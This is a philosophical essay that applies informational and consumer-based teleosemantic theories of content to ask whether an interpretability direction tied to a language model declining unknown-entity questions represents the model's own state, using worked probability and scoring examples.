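# Consumer-Based Teleosemantics and Representations of a Transformer's Own States

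## When is an activation about the model's own state?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes one thing represent another. A map represents a coastline because people draw and read it that way. The states of a frog's brain have no such readers, so if some of them represent flies, something other than convention must explain why. Teleosemantic theories appeal to function, or what a state or mechanism is for, which they usually determine from a history of selection or learning. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea have developed versions that emphasize a signal's consumer, the mechanism that uses it. These theories were built for animals and brains, but they are now relevant to large language models, whose internal states researchers can record and alter. When a model declines to answer a question, does anything inside it represent the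 model's own ignorance, or only some fact about the question?

### The athlete case

A user asks a language model where a little-known basketball player was born. Partway through the computation, a pattern in the model's internal activity becomes strong, and the model replies that it does not know. When the user asks the same question about Michael Jordan, the pattern stays weak and the model answers "Brooklyn".

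The case simplifies a real experiment. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemma 2 models prompts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and found patterns that separate the names a model can recall facts about from the names it cannot. When asked about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, the unaltered model declined to answer.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. Multi-layer perceptrons process information within a token position, and attention layers move information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a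 Large Language Model*). In the athlete case, early attention heads (the units of an attention layer) gather the parts of the player's name at the name's last token. Later heads carry facts such as a birthplace from there to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins.

The numbers at one position form a vector, the activation *x*, with perhaps a few thousand dimensions. A direction *d* is a vector in the same space. If *d* has length one, the dot product *x · d* is how far the activation extends along it, which measures how strongly a feature is present. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They looked for directions that were active on most unknown names and few known ones. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right,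 and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Other researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations.

Probes and dictionaries show correlations. To find out what a direction *d* does, researchers steer along it. They add a multiple of *d* to the residual stream during a run, replacing *x* with *x + αd*, and see how the model's behaviour changes. Steering along the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Steering along the known-name direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

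These interventions added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) found that setting the same unknown-name direction to values it takes on ordinary questions barely changes how often the model abstains. So the athlete case is an idealisation, because it assumes a direction that contributes to the reply at its natural strength.

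### Content and error

Machine-learning researchers would readily say that such a direction "represents" something. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that engineers use the word loosely, for any internal encoding that a model can use, while philosophers require more than correlation or causal sensitivity. Some of the confusion arises because people use the word "feature" both for a piece of the model and for the property it encodes, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call the piece of the model the vehicle and what it represents the content. Here the vehicle is the direction, and the dispute is about what it represents rather than whether it exists.

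A state that has content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The person's mental state has the paper as its target and *cat* as its content, and because the two don't match, the state is a misrepresentation. We can therefore find out what a state represents by working out when it would be in error. Suppose the athlete direction becomes strongly active for Michael Jordan. Most people would want to call that a mistake, but it could be a mistake about Jordan's fame, about what the model has in memory, or about the answer the model was about to give.

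Correlation won't settle whether an activation is about the model's own state. Landau and Keren describe Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs in response to dogs and, occasionally, to horses in bad light. On a theory that equates content with cause, the state represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, so it is correct every time. The problem is acute for the athlete direction because obscure names, failed retrievals and false guesses mostly occur together. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by the model's success rather than by the players' fame, but sorting by fame would probably have produced much the same list.

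The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for an activation to represent a property, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a paraphrase of them. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, treats the possibility of misrepresentation more as a test that a theory of content must pass than as something that determines content. That leaves information and use to determine content, and much of the disagreement is about how to weigh them.

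### Taking a state as input

There is a quick argument that the direction must be about the model. Because the direction arises in the middle of the network, its immediate causes are earlier activations. Those are states of the model, so the direction responds to the model's own state and is therefore about that state.

The argument proves too much. Every layer takes earlier activations as input, so by this reasoning an activation that stands for Paris, or for the plural, would also be about the model. Similarly, the visual cortex gets its signals from the retina, but people see the street rather than their retinas. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use the example of sentiment. A model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as favourable, but no one takes this to show that it introspects on them. The paper concludes that a computation is "second-order"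 only if its content concerns another state, and that having another state as input is not enough.

A reliable effect on what the model says about itself doesn't make an activation about the model's own state either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passes some threshold. If tampering tends to lengthen the vector, the rule will detect tampering reliably and through a direct causal path, but without monitoring the state as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation supplies "love", though nothing in the model registered a thought about love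 before the word came out. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness therefore requires a metacognitive representation, an internal state that registers the fact about the model before or during the report. Lindsey concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of one.

In the athlete case, the grammar of the reply is only weak evidence that the activation is about the model's own state. "I don't know" is a sentence about the speaker, but the direction that helped produce it may only make those words more likely.

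Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of stronger evidence, though they regard none as conclusive. The activation should generalise as one would expect from its supposed content. Later processes should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge or to calibrate confidence. And the supposed content should be separable from the cue that triggers the activation. The underlying challenge comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks what calling something a representation adds to calling it a reliable relay. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, closing or opening a circuit. Saying that the strip represents the temperature explains little more, unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

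### Four candidate contents

One candidate for the content of the athlete direction is *the subject is obscure*. This content is about the world, because few people have written about the player, and that would be true even if nobody had built the model. A direction with this content is a first-order representation, which means it represents something other than a representation.

Another possible content is *nothing has been retrieved*, meaning that the attention heads that carry birthplaces have delivered nothing to the end of the prompt. This is about the model in the way that a fuel gauge is about the car. But the direction that Ferrando and colleagues studied appears at the player's name, before those heads act, and they found that it disrupts the heads' attention. A signal at that point could at best predict that nothing will be retrieved.

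*The answer being formed is probably false* is a different kind of content. Only a representation can be false, so this content presupposes another state in the model that represents the player as born somewhere, and it is about whether that state is correct. A direction with this content would be a metarepresentation, which is a state whose correctness condition refers to a representational property of another state.

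The last candidate, *withhold the answer*, is only a command. It describes nothing, so it cannot be true or false, though later layers may or may not carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast between beliefs, which are true or false, and motor instructions, which the body executes correctly or incorrectly. A signal could combine a command with a description, so finding that the direction works as a command would not show that it has no other content.

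The three descriptive candidates agree about the ordinary case. It takes odder cases to pull them apart.

| What happens | Subject is obscure | Nothing retrieved | Answer probably false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor player; the model finds nothing and is about to guess | true | true | true |
| Minor player whose birthplace the model happens to have learned, and retrieves | true | false | false |
| Famous player whose birthplace the model never learned | false | true | true |
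| Famous player; the model retrieves the city where the player grew up | false | false | true |
| Minor Icelandic player; the model finds nothing and is about to guess Reykjavík, a good bet | true | true | false |

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the model's known-name and known-answer features were active, though weakly, and the model refused to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. They suggest that the model recognised the name but lacked the answer. If so, the signal tracked the name's familiarity even though the model did not know the answer.

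The phrase "about the model's own state" is therefore ambiguous. A direction could be about the model's machinery, in the way a gauge is about the machine it measures, without being about whether anything the model represents is true. Saying that a model "knows what it doesn't know" seems to require the much stronger claim that the direction is about whether what the model represents is true.

### The proposal and its rivals

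Consumer-based teleosemantics offers a way to choose among the candidates, based on what the direction helps a later part of the network do. Under the proposal examined here, the direction is about the model's own state if a downstream mechanism uses it to guard against or correct errors in first-order processing.

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) describes a representation as standing between a producer, which sends it, and a consumer, which receives it. The two cooperate in the sense that their proper functions fit together. A mechanism's proper function is what its predecessors did that explains why mechanisms of its kind were kept or copied. In the athlete case, the producer is whatever in the earlier layers activates the direction, and the consumer is whatever in the later layers changes the reply from the name of a city to "I don't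 know". On Millikan's view, the representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its proper function in the normal way.

If training preserved this consumer because it reduced false answers, then stopping an answer helps only when the answer would have been false, so falsehood seems to be part of the content. Pain and Mann reach a similar conclusion about the brain. According to predictive processing theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on prediction-error signals. Pain and Mann argue that these signals represent the discrepancy between a prediction and what it predicts. Shea has a test for when such a signal represents another representation.

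The weakest step is the inference that an activation is about errors because it helps prevent them. Driving instructors teach drivers to slow down in fog because it reduces mistakes, but a driver who does so has noticed fog, not a mistake. A model could likewise avoid false answers by abstaining whenever a player is obscure, without having any state that represents falsehood, so it isn't enough for abstention to improve accuracy. The consumer's success has to depend on the answer being false, and the player's obscurity must not explain that success equally well.

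Other views conflict with the proposal at different points. On informational theories, a signal's content is what it carries information about, so the athlete direction's content depends on what activates it. On structural theories, content depends on a resemblance between a pattern of internal states and a pattern outside them, as with a map, so a single direction would have content only through its place in the pattern. The first-order reading explains apparent self-monitoring using only signals about the input or the task, or bare causal triggers. A more basic doubt is whether training gives the parts of a transformer proper functions at all, since without them a teleosemantic theory would assign the athlete direction no content.

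## The view that content is fixed by what the signal carries information about

Researchers who study brains or neural networks usually assign content to an internal state by varying the input, recording the state, and naming it after whatever it correlates with most strongly. An informational theory of content holds that what a signal represents depends only on such statistical relations between the signal and other things, so its history and use do not matter.

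### Content by measurement

In 1959 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the cats various patterns and characterised each cell by the pattern it responded to most strongly. Many neuroscientists still work this way, as Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. Ferrando and colleagues found their unknown-name direction in much the same way. A probe instead starts from the activation and infers the property that probably goes with it.

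An informational theory fits both practices, and applying it doesn't require knowing how a system evolved or what its training rewarded. But it has difficulty accounting for error. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that *S* only if the probability of *S*, given that state and certain background conditions, is 1. Hardly any brain state is that reliable, and a state that guarantees what it represents can never misrepresent it.

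The psychologist Marius Usher replaced certainty with a comparison. According to Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the kind of thing most likely to cause it, even on occasions when something else did. The measure is mutual information, which for a signal *R* and a source *S* is

MI(*R*; *S*) = log₂ [ P(*R* and *S*) / (P(*R*) P(*S*)) ].

This is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. The fraction equals P(*R*|*S*)/P(*R*), and it also equals P(*S*|*R*)/P(*S*). If we hold the signal fixed and compare sources, P(*R*) cancels; if we hold the source fixed and compare signals, P(*S*) cancels. That leaves two conditions. *R* represents *S* if and only if

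1. P(*R*|*S*) > P(*R*|*S′*) for every other source *S′*, and
2. P(*S*|*R*) > P(*S*|*R′*) for every other signal *R′*.

The first condition is that, of all the things that might set off the signal *R*, *S* is the most likely to do so. The second is that, of all the signals in the system, *R* makes *S* most probable. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate these conditions with two groups of neurons. Dogs, wolves and fat cats can all set off the first group, but dogs do so most reliably, so it meets the first condition for dogs. The second group responds to mammals in general. Even if dogs set it off most reliably, it doesn't represent dogs, because activity in the first group is better evidence that a dog is there.

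On this view, error needs no special treatment. If a wolf sets off the dog signal, the signal is wrong, because dogs are still its most likely cause. Usher (2004), *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats such errors as part of the normal operation of a noisy classifier rather than as malfunctions. Even a signal that is usually wrong can have the right content. A vulnerable animal's danger signal may go off far more often than danger appears, but it can still represent danger if danger is more likely to set it off than rustling leaves are.

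Usher also argues that present correlations matter more than past ones. Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then to sort animals by other features (Usher's example is long legs). Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats began responding to the new category. Usher thinks a historical theory should probably say that these neurons still represent cats, whereas the informational theory says they represent the category they now track. Anyone who has retrained a network and seen a unit change its behaviour is likely to agree with Usher.

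Under this theory, an experiment could also answer the question about the athlete direction. A researcher would measure how often the direction is active when the player is obscure, when the model has retrieved nothing, and when the answer being formed is false. Which figure is highest would depend on the unusual cases where only some of these conditions hold. The researcher would then check whether any other direction is a better sign of the condition with the highest figure. This is an advantage over theories that have to explain what the direction is for.

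### How perception becomes metarepresentation

The problem arises when the comparison includes internal states. Sebastián and Artiga (2020), in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, consider someone watching a red object move. The visual system processes colour and motion along separate pathways, so one state represents red, another represents motion, and a later state combines them. The later state surely represents a moving red object, but the object affects it only through the two earlier states.

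A theorem called the data processing inequality applies to any such chain. If *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*, then

I(*Y*; *Z*) ≥ I(*X*; *Z*),

where I is mutual information averaged over all the values the variables can take. *Z* carries at least as much information about the intermediate state as about the original source, because each step can lose information about the source and no step can add any. (Sebastián and Artiga print a companion inequality, I(*X*; *Y*) ≥ I(*X*; *Z*). It holds for the same chain, but their argument needs the one above.)

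Usher's first condition concerns particular states rather than averages, but a parallel result holds for it. If the intermediate state is either on or off, P(*Z*|*X*) is a weighted average of the probability of *Z* when that state is on and the probability of *Z* when it is off, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half about obscure players and half about famous ones. An early state *E* is active for 450 of the questions about obscure players and 50 of those about famous ones. A later signal *R* depends only on *E*, and is active 90% of the time when *E* is active and 10% of the time when it isn't.

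*E* makes *R* active with probability 0.90. For obscurity the probability is 0.82, since *R* is active on 410 of the 500 questions about obscure players. *R* carries about 0.53 bits of information about *E* and 0.32 bits about obscurity, so the first condition selects *E* over the player's obscurity as the content of *R*. The second condition gives the same result, because *R* is the best sign of *E* apart from *E* itself, and it is a worse sign of obscurity than *E* is (0.82 against 0.90). By Usher's conditions, *R* represents *E*, and *E* represents obscurity.

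This example wasn't meant to involve self-monitoring. *R* could be a second, noisier copy of a signal about the player. The result revives the quick argument that every activation downstream of another is about the model, now supported by a theorem, though only in a weak sense of "about the model". Sebastián and Artiga acknowledge that on some views, including Shea's, a metarepresentation must represent another state *as* a representation, which *R* doesn't do. They reply that the theory still assigns *R* the wrong object, because *R* ought to represent something external.

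Two philosophers challenged this half of the argument when Sebastián and Artiga presented an earlier version, *Information and Metacognition*. Dan Ryder noticed that the original example compared the moving red object with the motion state alone. Many moving things aren't red, so the motion state is often active without the combined state. Ryder proposed using the colour and motion states together, and Sebastián and Artiga adopted his suggestion.

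Rosa Cao objected that perception is full of constancies. A red ball looks red in sunlight and in shade, although the early visual states differ, so any one of those early states may predict the final state less well than the ball does. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the ball still predicts the final state no better than the whole set of early states, taken as "this one or that one or the other".

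This reply succeeds too easily in a transformer. The activations at every position in one layer determine everything the later layers compute from them, so for any direction in a later layer, some set of earlier states makes it active with probability 1. No fact about basketball players can give a higher probability. The states in that set may have nothing in common except their effect on the direction, so the set would be a strange thing for the direction to represent. Ryder takes the difficulty to be general. A visual state that represents squares correlates better with squares in good light than with squares overall, so an informational theory has to rule out "square in good light" as a content, and the statistics provide no reason to do so.

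### How metarepresentation becomes perception

Sebastián and Artiga also argue that, conversely, the informational view can wrongly imply that a state about another state is about the world. This is harder to show, because the data processing inequality helps the informational theorist in a simple chain. A metarepresentation will tend to correlate best with the nearby state it is about.

They begin with the second condition. Perhaps the state that registers "I am seeing red" becomes active only when the underlying state is strong. It would then be a better sign of red things than the underlying state is, so the second condition would pair it with red things. They give the underlying state a probability of 0.6 when a red object is present and the stronger activation a probability of 0.8, but strong activation can't be more probable than activation of any strength. The point still holds if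 we read the figures as probabilities of a red object given each state.

To defeat the first condition, Sebastián and Artiga add a second causal route that bypasses the first-order state. Let *E* again be a state that represents players as obscure, and let *M* be a later signal whose function is to register that *E* is active. *E* turns *M* on 50% of the time, and unusually spelled names also turn *M* on directly, 80% of the time. In this sample, all of the obscure players and none of the famous ones have unusually spelled names.

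| Questions | Number | *M* active |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure player, *E* active | 400 | 360 |
| Obscure player, *E* inactive | 100 | 80 |
| Famous player, *E* active | 100 | 50 |
| Famous player, *E* inactive | 400 | 0 |

*M* is active on 88% of the questions about obscure players but on only 82% of those where *E* is active. It is also the better sign of obscurity: 90% of the questions that activate *M* are about obscure players, against 80% of those that activate *E*. Both conditions therefore favour obscurity over *E* as the content of *M*. (The spelling would tie with obscurity here, so the example compares only the two contents in dispute.)

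Cao objects that this half begs the question. If an external fact predicts *M* better than any internal state does, we need a reason to call *M* a metarepresentation. The only reason in the example is the stipulation that *M* has the job of registering *E*, and an informational theorist doesn't recognise jobs. Sebastián and Artiga reply that the theorist can't just accept the result, because the two contents explain very different behaviour. Their reply is fair for human beings, who can undoubtedly think about their own thoughts, but it has less force for a language model, whose ability to do so is in dispute.

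A small change to the sample makes a stronger case against the theory. Suppose half the players in each group have unusual names and the model is unchanged. *M* is now active on 64% of the questions about obscure players and 70% of those where *E* is active, so the first condition favours *E*. On this theory, the content has switched from the player to the model's own state just because the questions are different.

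Usher answers worries of this kind by assuming a neutral context, in which circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. It is hard to say which context would be neutral for a language model. The training text, users' conversations and a researcher's test set contain very different mixtures of players, and the statistics give no reason to prefer one mixture over the others.

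### Excluding the system's own states

Chris Eliasmith's *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005) anticipates the first of these problems. Eliasmith starts from the rule that a signal refers to the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence. He concedes that this rule leads to "a kind of solipsism", because a neuron's activity probably depends most on the neurons that send it input. He therefore applies the rule only to causes outside the system, by which he means the complete nervous system. In the version that Sebastián and Artiga quote, the referent must be something that "does not fall under the computational description". Activity in the visual cortex depends heavily on activity in the thalamus, but the two are computationally related, so the thalamus cannot be the referent.

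Eliasmith argues that this is legitimate, since a theory of representation is by nature about how a system relates to what it represents. Sebastián and Artiga find the clause ad hoc. They add that it may be circular, because some philosophers hold that we can't say which computation a system performs until we know what its states represent.

Their most serious complaint is that the clause rules out too much. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a person consciously sees red only if some further brain state represents the state that represents red. These theories may well be false, but they are empirical, so a definition of representation shouldn't rule them out. Eliasmith's clause would, because both states belong to the brain's computation.

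The consequence is just as unwelcome for language models. Every activation falls under the computational description of the model, so no direction could represent whether another state was active or whether an answer in progress was false. The answer to the question about the athlete direction would be no, whatever the experiments found. A researcher could let a small monitoring circuit represent states elsewhere in the model by treating the circuit as the system and the rest of the network as its surroundings, but then the answer would depend on where the researcher drew the boundary.

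Another option is to let a signal's content cover many states instead of choosing one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms describes a signal's informational content as a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each possible state. Cao accepts lists that include both external and internal states. Sebastián and Artiga object that a perception and a metarepresentation would then have similar lists, each with entries for the player and for the earlier activation. The list may summarize the statistics accurately, but we can't use it to determine whether the direction is in error when the player is obscure and the model can still answer correctly.

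### What the producer is supposed to respond to

Artiga and Sebastián give a separate reason to think that statistics alone don't fix content. They describe a predator that avoids stinging bees and is often fooled by harmless flies that look like them. If the flies set off the predator's avoidance signal as reliably as the bees do, the signal fails the first condition for bees. If the bees then evolve to look less like the flies, the view implies that the signal comes to represent flies. Yet the predator refuses to eat the flies, which makes no sense if the signal correctly represents harmless food.

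Functions can supply the missing standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too damaged to do so. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that such functions depend on past natural selection, so a signal could have the function of indicating bees even if it now usually indicates flies.

Dretske and Neander both build on this idea and focus on the signal's producer. In Dretske's later work, a state can acquire its function through learning. Suppose an animal has an internal state that tends to occur when food is near. If the animal is rewarded for approaching when the state occurs, conditioning strengthens the link between the state and the approach. The state now helps control behaviour *because* it indicated food, so it acquires the function of indicating food. It can then be wrong when it occurs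 without food.

Neander's account is closer to perceptual neuroscience. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to by making that state. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and Neander thinks they represent such things, even though the frog benefits only when the thing is food. In the athlete case, this approach favours a modest content. If the producer's function is to respond to unfamiliar names, its signal represents something about the name or the player, even if the benefit of abstaining comes from avoiding false answers.

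The repair seems to give the right kind of answer to the question about metarepresentation. A perceptual state has the function of indicating something outside, and a metarepresentation has the function of indicating another representation. But Sebastián and Artiga warn that the same question arises about function. The late visual state has always carried information about the moving red object by carrying information about the colour and motion states that cause it, so we need a reason to suppose that its function is to carry information about the object rather than about those states.

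Neander's partial answer is that the visual system responds to its early states as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. That works well for vision, where it is obvious which is the means and which is the end, but this is much less obvious for the athlete direction. Training might strengthen the link between an existing signal and the words "I don't know". If the signal occurred with obscure players, failed retrievals and false guesses during training, any of these could be what it was kept for indicating, and the others would be means or side effects.

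Sebastián and Artiga suggest that a more specific notion of function might settle such cases, perhaps by appeal to the selection process or to the mechanism that sends or receives the signal. In that case, they add, function alone might determine content, and correlation might become irrelevant to it. Cao thinks that would be no loss, because correlations are often easier to observe than functions and would remain useful evidence of a signal's function. Millikan goes further and looks for the content in what the signal's consumer needs.

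## Millikan's view: content is fixed by what the signal's consumer needs

Millikan presented this theory in a 1984 book and condensed it in a 1989 paper. It gives much less weight to a signal's usual causes than to what the signal's consumer needs. The theory seems to favour interpreting the athlete direction as being about wrong answers, even if the direction responds only to obscure names.

### From function to content

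A mechanism can have a proper function that it rarely performs. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which occurs whenever something moves too close to the eye. Most blinks keep nothing out of the eye, but animals still have the reflex because a few blinks do keep something out.

A state that has never occurred before can have a function too. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the surroundings. Similarly, an activation could have a function even if that exact vector never arose in training, as long as the mechanism that produced it has one. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* points out that when such a mechanism works in poor conditions, its product may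 be incapable of doing what it is supposed to do.

The producer and the consumer of a signal can also be separate animals. Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they look up. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) uses these calls to state the theory in general form. Suppose a consumer responds to a signal *R* with behaviour *B*, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end *E*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* leads to *E*. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call represents an eagle.

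Papineau imagines that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. Responding to a false alarm takes only a glance and brings no benefit, while ignoring a real eagle can be fatal. The monkeys keep responding to the call because doing so helped on the few occasions when there was an eagle, so the call still represents an eagle, which makes most of the calls false.

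Millikan calls *C* a Normal condition, with a capital N to distinguish it from what is usual. To find it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we look at past occasions when consumers of this kind did what led to their preservation, and ask which correspondences between signals and the world help explain how they did it. This excludes success by luck. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream it believes is full. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. It gets water despite its false belief, but not in the Normal way.

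Millikan adds that every signal belongs to a family, and that a single mapping rule pairs each member of the family with a condition. An eagle call corresponds to an eagle being near the place of the call when it is made. The rule for honeybee dances is richer: the length and direction of part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. For the athlete direction, the simplest rule would pair strong activation during a question with some condition concerning that question. Stronger activation could represent a greater chance of error, but only if the response of later layers varies with the activation's strength.

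Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that this requirement adds no substantive constraint on content. For any set of signals and any equally large set of conditions, some rule pairs them, so the consumer's function has to select the right rule.

### Describing and commanding

Millikan distinguishes directive from descriptive representations with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake, but if an inventory doesn't match, the list is wrong. A directive representation, like a shopping list, has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation, like an inventory, guides its consumer successfully only if what it represents is already the case.

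Millikan thinks that the simplest signals both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The vervets' predator calls are probably examples. The eagle call describes an eagle as present and directs the monkeys to look up. These are different contents, but the call leads directly to the behaviour, without the monkeys having to form a belief about eagles, recall a desire to survive and work out what to do.

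A direction that makes later layers decline could likewise have the directive content *withhold the answer* and also describe the condition that makes declining worthwhile. If declining is its only effect, it is probably a pushmi-pullyu representation. A purely descriptive signal would need more machinery, because the model would have to combine it with a goal. If the model used a direction in several ways, perhaps to hedge in one context and to look something up in another, that would be evidence that the direction is purely descriptive.

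On Millikan's theory, a signal can therefore easily have descriptive content, because any command that is worth obeying only in certain conditions also describes those conditions as holding. It would be unsurprising if the athlete direction had some descriptive content, and the harder problem is to find out which condition it describes.

### A thousand questions

Assume for now that training can give parts of a network proper functions, and that it preserves whatever raises the model's score. A model gets 1,000 questions about players' birthplaces. Some players are rare, meaning they seldom appear in the training text, and the others are common. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0. The model answers correctly if it knows the birthplace and incorrectly if it doesn't.

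| Player | Questions | Score from answering | Change if the model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, unknown to the model | 450 | −450 | +450 |
| Common, known | 450 | +450 | −450 |
| Rare, known | 60 | +60 | −60 |
| Common, unknown | 40 | −40 | +40 |

A model that never abstains gets 510 answers right and 490 wrong, for a score of 20. If it abstains whenever the player is rare, it avoids 450 wrong answers but gives up 60 right ones, so it scores 410. If it abstains exactly when it doesn't know the answer, it scores 510.

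Suppose training has produced a model that abstains when a player's name is rare. The producer detects rare names, and the consumer turns the resulting signal into "I don't know". For a rare player, abstaining gains a point if the model's answer would have been wrong and loses a point if it would have been right. For a player the model doesn't know, abstaining gains a point whether the player is rare or common. The benefit depends on whether the answer would have been wrong, and the player's rarity makes no further difference.

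The player's obscurity explains why the signal occurred, but error explains why acting on it helped. This meets the proposal's requirement that obscurity not explain the consumer's success equally well. The case closely resembles that of the cautious monkeys. Like glances at clouds, the 60 unnecessary abstentions contribute nothing to the consumer's preservation.

The result depends on how training scores the answers. If a wrong answer lost *w* points instead of 1, abstaining based on rarity would change the total by 450*w* − 60, which raises the score only if *w* is greater than about 0.13. If wrong answers had no penalty, abstaining could never raise the score. A model might still abstain, but not because training had preserved a mechanism for avoiding wrong answers.

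### When the model has retrieved nothing

Suppose that for 440 of the 490 questions the model can't answer, it retrieves nothing and would have to guess, and for the other 50 it retrieves a false answer, such as the city where the player grew up. Abstaining gains a point in either case. The model would score 460 if it abstained only when it had retrieved nothing, and 70 if it abstained only when it had retrieved a false answer.

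In the 440 cases, the model does not yet represent the player as born anywhere, so unless a guess has begun to form, there is no state for the direction to represent as false. In all 490 cases, though, *an answer given now would be wrong*, and this is the content that Millikan's theory most naturally assigns to the direction.

This content is weaker than what we were looking for. A warning that a bridge would collapse under a lorry is about the bridge as it stands, even if the bridge never collapses. Similarly, the direction could be about what the model is disposed to answer and whether that answer would be true. Its correctness condition mentions falsehood, as a metarepresentation's may, but in most cases the model never gives the answer that would be false.

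This forward-looking content fits the timing, since a signal at the player's name comes early enough to predict a wrong answer but too early to register a failed retrieval.

*Nothing has been retrieved* is still a serious candidate for the signal's content. Suppose the 50 false retrievals consist of all 40 unknown common players and 10 of the rare ones. A rarity detector would then have caught 440 empty retrievals and only 10 false ones, so nearly every success in the consumer's history would have been a case of empty retrieval. But a Normal condition has to explain the successes, not just accompany most of them. If 20 of the 440 guesses would have been right, abstaining would have lost a point in each of those 20 cases, even though the model had retrieved nothing. Abstaining still helps the consumer because the answer would be wrong. If the guesses were never right, the history would give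 us less reason to prefer one content to the other.

The 50 false retrievals are the best place to look for a metarepresentation, because in those cases the model already contains a state that is false. The rarity detector catches only 10 of them, and it catches those because the names are rare. A mechanism that training had preserved because it stopped false retrievals would be a much better candidate for a representation of the model's errors.

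### Too many needs, or needs too specific

Critics argue that consumers need too many things for their needs to determine content. A frog's prey-catching system uses a visual signal to catch food, so on Millikan's view the signal represents frog food. But the frog also needs oxygen and gravity, which the signal surely doesn't represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several interpreters defend Millikan by limiting the content to conditions specific to the signal, meaning that when the signal is absent, the consumer doesn't require them and they don't Normally hold. This reply works well for the athlete direction. Useful abstention requires intact later layers and a readable prompt, but those are in place whether or not the direction is active.

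Other needs do vary with the signal. An infected fly can make the frog ill, and a nearby crow can eat the frog before the frog benefits from its meal. So perhaps the signal represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. The model presents a similar problem. Abstaining raises its score only if the scoring program would have marked the answer wrong. If the program's list of birthplaces contains a mistake, a false answer may earn a point. The direction might therefore represent that the program would reject the answer, rather than that the answer would be false.

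Millikan replies that the frog's signal could represent uninfected food only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that correspond to uninfected food. For that, the system would have to be sensitive to stimuli that carry information about infection, and there are no such stimuli.

This reply appeals to what the producer can detect, which is awkward for the proposal about the athlete direction. A producer that detects only rarity can't distinguish the 450 rare players whom the model doesn't know from the 60 whom it does. If a similar insensitivity keeps infection out of the content of the frog's signal, it seems to keep error out of the content of the athlete direction. Millikan could say that rarity is at least good evidence of error, since the model would be wrong about 88% of the rare players. But if most flies are healthy, a small, dark, moving thing is also good evidence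 of uninfected food. It is hard to find a standard of sensitivity that excludes infection but admits error.

Millikan rejects the label "consumer theory", though her early writings often suggest it. In later work, she holds that representations always carry natural information about their contents when their producers work Normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this changes the original theory. If it does, the calculation supports the proposal less strongly, because the consumer's need is then only part of what determines content.

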